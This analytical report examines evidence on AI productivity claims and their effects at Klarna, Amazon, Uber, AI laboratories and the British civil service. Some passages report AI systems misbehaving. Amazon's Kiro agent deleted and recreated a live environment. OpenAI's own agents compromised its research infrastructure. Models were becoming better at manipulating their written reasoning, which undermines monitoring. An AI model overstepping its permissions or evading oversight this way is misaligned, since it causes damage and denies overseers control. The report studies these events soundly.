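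The figure of 700 agents was calculated from the number of chats, not by counting people who had lost their jobs. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents would have just under three minutes for each of 2.3 million chats. The assistant was therefore probably handling many short, simple chats, unless human agents usually handled several at once. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of whether the assistant could have replaced the agents who dealt with disputes and fraud.

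In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. He admitted that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Many commentators presented this as proof that Klarna's AI assistant had failed.

Klarna gives a different account. It kept the assistant, which continued to handle about two-thirds of enquiries, and described the new agents as an addition for customers who needed more help. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. These figures also come from Klarna, but they fit the known facts better than the story of a failed experiment. The 2024 claim was probably right about the volume of work, but it exaggerated by suggesting that service would be just as good, a suggestion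 Klarna later withdrew.

### Spending for fear of falling behind

Many executives have not waited to test claims like Klarna's before investing. In a survey of 2,000 chief executives that IBM published in May 2025, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood what value these would bring. Respondents said only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI and advice about it, and the question about falling behind covered technology in general, but the survey is still the most direct evidence from executives themselves of pressure to adopt AI.

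The survey by Baslandze and colleagues cannot show whether firms invest in AI to keep up with competitors, because that was not on the list of reasons given to executives. Of the reasons listed, executives rated production efficiency as the most important, followed by better decisions and labour productivity. Cutting labour costs came near the bottom.

Some of the pressure comes from boards of directors. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that 77% of board members expect AI to bring productivity gains and cost savings. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes Jeff Christian, an executive recruiter who has seen some companies replace 20% to 30% of their leadership team for failing to move to AI. Christian earns money when companies replace executives, so the figure may not be typical. But an executive who hears such stories has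 a personal reason to spend on AI, whatever the company's results. Some employers, including Amazon, passed the pressure on by setting targets for how much their staff use AI.

Gartner's findings of October 2026 show that poor results have done little to restrain spending on AI. Kelly (2026), in *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, reports that just 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. More than a third of AI projects had run over budget. Yet 85% of companies planned to spend more the next year, according to TechSpot.

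Sceptics can exaggerate these figures, just as vendors exaggerate theirs. Kelly's headline presents the 3% as the share of companies that have "recorded cost savings", and TechSpot similarly writes that 97% were unable to achieve savings through productivity alone. Neither claim follows, because a company that aimed to cut costs by 10% and managed 6% missed its goal but still saved a lot. The 85% also needs care, because the news site IT-Online gives the same percentage from a Gartner survey of early 2026, in which leaders described their plans for that year.

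Other surveys find benefits at far more companies, including one by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, cited by TechSpot, and one by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by TechInformed. Much of the disagreement comes from the surveys' different definitions of a benefit.

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any effect on sales per employee in three years | 89% saw none |
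| PwC, 4,454 chief executives | Any benefit to costs or revenue | 56% saw none |
| McKinsey, 1,719 respondents | A positive contribution to operating profit | 37% saw one |
| Gartner | Reaching the desired savings through productivity | 3% did |

McKinsey's 37% had hardly changed in a year, although the tools had improved a great deal in that time.

None of this proves that rivals' claims caused the spending. Executives may have invested because they reasonably expected AI to improve, and most would probably have spent something without any pressure. Some companies have also held back. Peck reports that banks have avoided major changes because they fear hacking or liability for an AI agent's mistakes, which suggests that companies can stay cautious despite considerable hype when they expect to pay for an accident themselves. Peck also reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment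 firm Apollo, sees companies outside the technology sector pulling back.

### Whether the gains are only late

Defenders of AI spending reply that gains always arrive late, because companies must reorganise before a new technology pays off. Peck notes that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains from computers came in the following decade. In this pattern, which economists call a J-curve, results stay flat or dip while a company retrains people and redesigns its work, and then rise. Rogelberg reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks, based on national growth figures, that the rise may already have begun.

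Some evidence from companies supports this. Gartner (2025) surveyed 1,973 managers and found that business units that redesigned their work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that only handed out AI tools and encouraged people to use them. Well-run units may be more likely both to redesign their work and to exceed their goals, so the redesign may not be the cause. Baslandze and colleagues found that implied gains were largest at companies that used AI to develop products or reach customers, and that cost cutting was not clearly linked to gains. If so, Gartner's question about savings does not measure AI's main benefit.

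But people can blame delay for any disappointing result unless they say when the gains should arrive. The executives in the larger survey did give a date, forecasting a 1.4% gain over the three years to about the end of 2028. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the questions twice a year, so this forecast can be checked. They regard their respondents as accurate forecasters, but their chart of sales forecasts shows that a firm that predicted ten points more growth than another went on to grow only about five points more. In Britain, at least, the gain that executives expected over three years rose from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% at the turn of the year.

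Even if the reply is right, it only partly supports the fear of falling behind. A company that needs years to reorganise has a reason to start early. But buying licences in a hurry is not reorganisation, nor is dismissing staff to pay for them, which may remove the people who know how the work is done.

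## Usage targets and code review at Amazon

Amazon sells AI coding tools and wants its own engineers to use them. Leaked documents and the company's replies show in unusual detail how its leaders went from predicting savings to setting usage targets, and what happened next.

### From predicted savings to targets

In June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff that the company would need fewer employees because of "efficiency gains" from AI. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October and another 16,000 in January 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Jassy told investors the October cuts were about culture, while the memo announcing them cited "transformative technology".

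Jassy predicted a direction but gave no figure to compare with measured gains. The closest available figure comes from a software engineer quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*. She recalls hearing that her team should do twice as much work because of AI, though she thought the tools did not reliably help. Studies at large companies found gains of about a quarter in completed code changes, so the expected doubling was inflated. But this is one anonymous employee's account, and other teams may have heard something different.

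Amazon's leaders also set a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that they tracked adoption closely. The target was not very demanding. Matt Garman, head of the cloud division Amazon Web Services (AWS), had already said that around 80% of developers used AI "in some way" each day, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*.

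Amazon may also have had motives other than a belief in large gains. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (November 2025) described a memo that steered engineers towards Kiro, which Amazon had released that July. Amazon wanted their feedback to improve the product, and it is embarrassing for a company that sells a coding tool if its own engineers prefer another. Amazon later let them use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as well, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

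Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that Amazon denies requiring teams to use AI or judging their performance by how much they use it. But one employee told 404 Media that managers had complained of too little AI use. Both accounts could be true, since a manager can pressure staff without a company rule.

### A ranking that rewarded waste

A weekly target measures how many people use a tool, so an employee can meet it with a single request. Kirorank, an internal dashboard, ranked employees by how much they used Kiro, so they always had a reason to use it more. Rankings like this usually count tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A guest on a programme by WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, pointed out that people treat tokens as a sign of productivity, although they are an input that the company pays for and not something it sells.

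Suppose two engineers fix the same bug. One gives an agent precise instructions and uses 50,000 tokens. The other gives vague instructions, and the agent fails several times and uses 500,000. A ranking by token use puts the second engineer far ahead, although the company paid ten times as much for the same fix.

Some Amazon employees went further and used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to run unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts, as Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported in May. Amazon withdrew Kirorank that month. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president for retail technology, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and acknowledged that the ranking had raised costs.

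Amazon announced a different reason for ending the ranking, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. A spokesperson also said that employees had built it as an experiment without formal approval. Kirorank is therefore weaker evidence of pressure from the top than many headlines suggested. Some staff enjoyed the competition and asked for it back. Meta's employees also had a ranking, "Claudeonomics", which reportedly closed in April, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*.

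In October Amazon published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to its engineers by one of its most senior engineers (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz calls counts of tokens, tool adoption and code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex, but still defends them as measures because they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), managers should compare their heaviest and lightest AI users and check whether the heaviest are producing more.

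The correlation may be real, but, as with the coding agents at Microsoft, it doesn't show that AI caused the extra output. It will probably also weaken once people know managers are watching the count, as Kirorank showed.

The memo also warns that people who do not learn to use AI "risk being left behind". DORA, a Google research programme that studies how teams deliver software, reports similar reasoning among some technology leaders elsewhere in the industry, who defend token rankings as a way to force developers to change so that the company survives its competitors. This argument puts pressure on firms to adopt AI even without any measured gain. It is not clear, though, whether any particular rival's claim led Amazon to set its target.

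### What failed, and what Amazon disputes

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system, and the tool deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Customers lost access for 13 hours to a service that tracks their costs, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon blamed engineers for setting access permissions wrongly, a mistake that could have caused the same trouble with any tool. The failure affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

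These accounts are compatible, since Kiro could delete the environment only because its permissions allowed it. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which also suggests that a check had been missing.

The failures of March 2026 were more serious. Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay or see prices. It was one of four severe incidents in a week. Treadwell asked engineers to attend a meeting that is normally optional. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

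Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had then let the mistake spread further than it should have. None of the incidents involved code written by AI.

Amazon responded to a narrower charge than the one in the note. A change can be AI-assisted even if a person typed every line, as in the wiki case. Amazon also discussed incidents from a single week, while the note described a pattern going back months. But whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting an error, and the note, as reported, did not include how many incidents involved AI or how many would have happened without it. Large failures also happen without AI coding tools. Amazon attributed a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software.

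The two sides also disagree about the new rules. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this in its public reply and to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Broader rules followed. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them, according to NDTV, which drew on internal documents reported by Business Insider. Treadwell called such measures "controlled friction". They are consistent with Amazon's denial if they covered all changes, whether or not AI had helped.

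Amazon accepts that AI played some part in one of the March incidents, but a wider link between AI and the company's outages is unproven. The evidence for a link to usage pressure is weaker still, because none of these reports shows that an engineer involved in an outage was using AI to meet a target or climb a ranking.

### Uber's budget

In April 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, admitted that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, as Bratton reported in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Uber had encouraged engineers to use AI tools as much as possible and had ranked them by how much they did. Uber's own AI agent was writing about 1,800 code changes a week, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026).

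In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, on whether all this had produced more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet", Macdonald said, though he allowed that customers might be getting more of them than Uber could show. Uber limited token spending for coding agents to $1,500 a month, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

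Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reported that Uber's AI costs were falling by August even though usage was still rising. Uber limited the length of sessions, showed engineers what each one was costing and tried cheaper models. It also stored the text of idle sessions for an hour instead of five minutes to avoid paying to process the same text again, which lowers the bill without changing what engineers produce.

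The overrun shows that Uber promoted heavy use of the tools before it could measure their benefit. It doesn't show that the tools were useless, because a very useful tool could also exceed a budget. The reports about Uber concern money, not weaker checks. Uber could correct its spending within months because the cost appeared on an invoice, but a company may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded until something breaks.

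### Does more code strain checking?

DORA's annual survey is the broadest evidence on this. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from technology professionals around the world and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The survey covers throughput (how quickly and efficiently a team delivers software) and instability (how unreliable its releases are). The researchers estimated how answers would differ between two people with the same traits, environment and processes if one used AI more.

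The heavier user would report faster delivery but less stable software. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, quotes the other estimates, which include better code quality, better team performance and about the same level of burnout. In the 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, AI use was associated with lower throughput, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. In 2025, it was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

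DORA (2025) writes that AI "increases delivery instability", but a survey can't establish a cause. Teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI sooner and break more things. The answers are also self-reported, though people who are enthusiastic about AI have no obvious reason to exaggerate how often their software fails. This makes the reports of instability harder to dismiss than the favorable findings. The same people report better code but less stable releases. One possible reason is that each piece of code looks fine to its author but causes problems when it is combined with the rest of the system. DORA's own explanation is that teams have sped up while the systems around them have not yet adapted.

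Failures can multiply even if AI makes each change only slightly riskier, because

failed changes = number of changes × share that fail

If a team makes 24% more changes and the failure rate stays at 5%, it has 24% more failures. If the rate rises to 6%, it has 49% more.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, gives much larger figures. It says a newer DORA report found that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would have merged less than half as many pull requests as before, but the post says their output rose. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from somewhere else.

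Logs avoid some of the problems of surveys. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes the company's own data, in which developers using AI merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, while their organisations delivered no more than before. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it has an interest in the subject. But Chen and Stratton, who sold no such tools, also found that the extra code piled up at review. Some executives have noticed the same problem. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, complained in September of "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to check.

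### Exaggeration, job cuts or too much code

Amazon's checks could have come under strain because its leaders believed exaggerated claims, because it was cutting costs, or because engineers really were producing more than their colleagues could review. The last two causes can combine. For example, a hypothetical team might write 100 changes a week and have time to review 110 properly. AI could then raise the number of changes by 24%, job cuts could reduce review time by 10%, or both could happen at once.

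| | Changes written | Changes the team can review | Left over each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| With AI | 124 | 110 | 14 |
| With job cuts | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| With both | 124 | 99 | 25 |

A team with more code than it can review has to let some of it wait, review all of it less carefully, or release some of it unreviewed. Job cuts that would hardly have mattered before AI now make this problem much worse.

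There is some evidence of cost-cutting at Amazon. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more incidents to handle each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Cost-cutting is hard to separate from belief in AI as an explanation, because Jassy had linked a smaller workforce to AI.

There is less evidence that exaggerated claims directly weakened the checks. The engineer's doubled workload and the admission that safeguards had not caught up with the tools are consistent with this, but no published document shows an Amazon manager removing a reviewer or skipping a review because of a productivity figure. All the reported rule changes made the rules stricter.

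Across the industry, the evidence favours a real rise in output that reviewers can't keep up with. This is the only one of the three explanations supported by data from many companies, and it doesn't require anyone to have been misled. The public evidence about Amazon is not enough to distinguish between the three. Exaggerated expectations probably did their harm indirectly, if at all, by encouraging leaders to roll out the tools quickly and to think they could manage with fewer people. Even if those leaders had expected a gain of only a quarter, they would have needed more time for review while they were cutting staff.

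## Safety commitments at AI laboratories under competition

AI laboratories have to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could escape its developers' control, and a bad result can delay a launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that requires specific safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The company must have those safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in the worst cases, before it develops the model further. OpenAI revised its policy in 2025 and Anthropic revised its own in 2026, and both companies wrote about their competitors when they did so.

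### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, allows the company to "adjust accordingly" (in this context, lower) its safeguards against a danger if another developer builds or releases a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

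The announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system. The policy also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which outsiders would find much harder to check. Even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause, its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

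OpenAI's argument depends on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others have created. If people can get dangerous help from a careless rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But small increases in risk can add up. Suppose that one careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and that each company that relaxes its safeguards in response adds 0.2 percentage points. Each company can call its own addition small, but five of them would double the risk. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, was among the clause's critics, according to Fortune (2025).

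The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI tracks most closely. OpenAI did this because it thought persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, not because of rivals. That definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Days of testing instead of months

Four days before OpenAI published the framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but had only days for the new o3 model. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI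 cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

In the framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) notes that the company had not abandoned tests led by people. Under the framework, every model that might reach a danger threshold goes through the automated tests, and OpenAI's safety advisers can ask for slower investigations by experts.

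Both accounts say that OpenAI sped up its testing to suit more frequent releases, but they differ on whether the tests got worse. Comparing six months with a few days probably overstates the loss, because computers can run in hours tests that once took people weeks, and a model that closely resembles the last one needs less new testing. Still, people involved in the work told the Financial Times that it had become less thorough, and automated tests find only the problems someone thought to test for.

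This is the most direct report of competition weakening a safeguard at a laboratory, although it comes from anonymous sources, who described pressure from rivals' releases. OpenAI's explanation is closer to what happened in ordinary software teams, where people produced more and those checking the work had to keep up.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) but removed it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

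| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training of equally capable models | Anthropic reports the gap, and promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | Anthropic must at least protect the model from theft by states | Anthropic recommends such protection to the whole industry, and itself promises security research, full records of AI development and outside review |
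| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act | Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |
| Telling the public about risks | Summaries of its reports when it releases a model | Risk reports every three to six months |

Anthropic's older policy already had an exception, though news reports often omit it. In a footnote, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them or was about to. As written, this was looser than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has gone ahead and keeps OpenAI's safeguards above the rival's. In 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise without waiting for a rival to do so, because it feared that a careful developer might pause while careless ones carried on and set the pace.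 It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) announced that it was easing its safety restrictions because tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

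*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the personal view of the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewriting. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the most demanding thresholds within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to secure the models against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much, and expected some companies not far behind to treat such a pause as an opportunity. Under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could also have forced Anthropic to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. The employee did not think Anthropic had actually made an unreasonable call.

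This last argument is sound, because a rule that punishes a company for measuring honestly will tend to produce measurements that suit the company. But any rule that can stop a company has this problem. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed the threshold. It did add outside review of its most capable models for cases where it withholds important details from the public, but the reviewers can only publish their criticism.

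Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. An Anthropic employee had already argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but accepted that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The critics have the stronger argument, because the promise mattered most when keeping it would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached.

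Anthropic had also loosened the policy in May 2025, this time without mentioning competitors. Version 2.2 no longer required the policy's new security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to do so added little to the dangers in question. It first applied the standard to a model that same month, and the employee who led the policy's later rewriting thought stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's own schedule may therefore have influenced this change more than its rivals' actions did.

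### Rivals' models and rivals' productivity

Neither company cited a rival's productivity as a reason for these changes. OpenAI wrote about a rival's dangerous system, and Anthropic about other developers that train and release models without strong protections. The policy changes came in April 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic published its staff's fourfold estimate in April 2026 and OpenAI published its count of agent-workdays that September, so these figures cannot have caused the changes. Executives had made looser claims earlier about how much of their code AI was writing, but neither company gave those claims as a reason.

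On paper, faster research calls for more safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tighter security once a model is as helpful as a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. If AI lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A laboratory that exaggerates how much AI speeds up its research therefore moves closer to triggering its own restrictions.

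Expectations about productivity may still have influenced Anthropic indirectly. Keeping the promise to pause seemed a large sacrifice because the company's leaders expected AI to improve fast, including at AI research. This belief about Anthropic's own progress looked sound by the autumn of 2026, when the company told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically faster research. Under version 2.2, it would then have had to secure its models against states, pause or use the footnote.

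A rival's claim could have a more direct effect through an appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

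Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race works similarly, in that the leader takes fewer precautions the closer it thinks its rival is. When a competitor announces that its research has greatly accelerated, it is harder for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lead. Even an exaggerated announcement could therefore release Anthropic from its promise to wait. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

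There is fair evidence that competition from rivals' models weakened safeguards, but almost none that productivity claims did. Even the evidence about rivals' models is largely the reasons that companies and their staff gave. Those may not be the real ones, since a company that wants to release a product sooner to make money can blame competition instead.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence that a laboratory in a race can stop by itself. On 20 July it discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. For about two weeks, until 6 August, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. It used most of the computing power still going to Astra, its newest class of model,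 to test the new protections.

OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, according to The Rundown AI, and described it in more detail in the September post that reported its research was speeding up. No agreement with rivals required the pause, but OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to stop, because agents that break into a company's systems endanger that company first. The pause was also short enough for OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

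On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. The framework's April 2025 text called for OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restricted work on Astra further by moving it into more secure environments. According to the post, the computing power it gave Astra fell by a further 59.2% over the next week, while the amount it gave other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reported that the rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

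These percentages also show roughly how much the restriction cut the total. If A is the computing power that Astra had before 7 August and B is the amount for all other models, then

0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A, so B ≈ 2.9A

Astra had been using about a quarter of all the computing power in these training workloads. Its use fell by 59.2%, but all but 15% of that drop was offset, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI had sharply restricted its most dangerous model, yet the company's hardware was almost as busy as before.

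The restriction may still have kept a powerful hacking model in a secure place, as intended. It may also have slowed OpenAI's research by more than 2%, since researchers had presumably given Astra that computing power because they thought it was the best use. One week is too short to tell. But a company that restricts only part of its work can easily move its effort to the rest. OpenAI drew this conclusion itself, writing that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power that new rules free up.

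Anthropic makes a similar argument about pauses, with other companies in place of other models. This is a good argument for broad agreements, but it doesn't show that a unilateral pause is useless, since a laboratory that pauses at least stops adding to the danger.

### The search for agreed limits

While OpenAI's pause was under way, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back an international system that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. An agreement that everyone can verify solves this problem. The employee who led Anthropic's rewriting thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model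 of the AI race. A company that prefers racing even to a joint pause will not sign such an agreement.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for slowing down. Pachocki explained that OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to see whether it is misbehaving, and that this was becoming less reliable. Models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it down. Pachocki concluded that no laboratory could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and called for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

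Yet Pachocki, a senior researcher, also linked the productivity of AI research to racing, writing that OpenAI was steering its research towards AI that improves itself because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". But Pachocki was describing what automation would make possible, not reacting to a rival's figure, and wanted stronger safeguards as a result. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found Pachocki's essay partly circular because it also presents more powerful AI as the best defence against powerful AI.

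Others at OpenAI besides Pachocki raised the question. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. In September Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside the company about how far and how fast the race could safely go. Like the petition, this is evidence that people at the laboratories were worried, but it doesn't show that their safeguards had weakened.

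Anthropic had already put a conditional promise into version 3.0 of its policy. The promise has two conditions. Anthropic must have strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a model able to dramatically speed up AI research, and all of those competitors must be able to argue strongly that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. If both conditions are met, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay development and release until it can. The promise requires no agreement between companies, but it doesn't apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument.

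For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. This is close to what Pachocki wants, but Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk from biological weapons is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies might settle the matter, but by the time they finish, more powerful models are available.

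Laboratories that are unsure how dangerous their own models are will find it hard to agree on a limit that applies to all of them. They would also have to decide which models the limit covers. If it covered only the most capable class, each company could move its computing power to slightly less capable models, much as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra.

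## The British civil service trial of Microsoft Copilot

Governments also publish figures for what AI saves, and one British figure is easy to trace from a survey question to ministers' statements. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, twelve government organisations gave 20,000 staff a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. GitHub's Copilot for programmers is a different product. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported the following June that users had saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

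### How 26 minutes became two weeks

The staff estimated the time savings themselves. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 people answered a survey in which they chose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial, averaged the answers using the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day.

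The Government Digital Service added that the saving would come to 13 days over a full working year. It did not say how long a day or a year it had in mind, but 225 days of 7.5 hours give exactly this result:

26 minutes × 225 = 5,850 minutes = 97.5 hours = 13 days

At this rate, each minute saved per day becomes half a working day per year. A later government trial of coding assistants seems to have used the same conversion, since Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* gives the yearly equivalent as 28 working days. Microsoft described the 13 days as "nearly two weeks", which understates the saving, because 13 working days are more than two and a half working weeks.

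The yearly figure assumes that people judged their savings correctly, would go on saving as much after the first three months, and would have done the same tasks without Copilot. Applying it to everyone with a licence also assumes that those who ignored the survey saved as much as those who answered, which is unlikely. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If that 20% saved nothing and the rest saved what the respondents claimed, the average falls to about 21 minutes.

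Microsoft nevertheless equated the saving to a full year's work by 1,130 people. That figure matches 20,000 people each saving 13 days, given a 230-day working year, so Microsoft appears to have assumed that every licence holder saved the full 13 days.

Even if the estimate of minutes saved were correct, it would not show that the civil service got more done. The Government Digital Service admitted it could not identify how people had spent the time they saved, and advised readers to consult other research on what such savings are worth.

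### What the Department for Business and Trade found

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, also ran its own, more detailed evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

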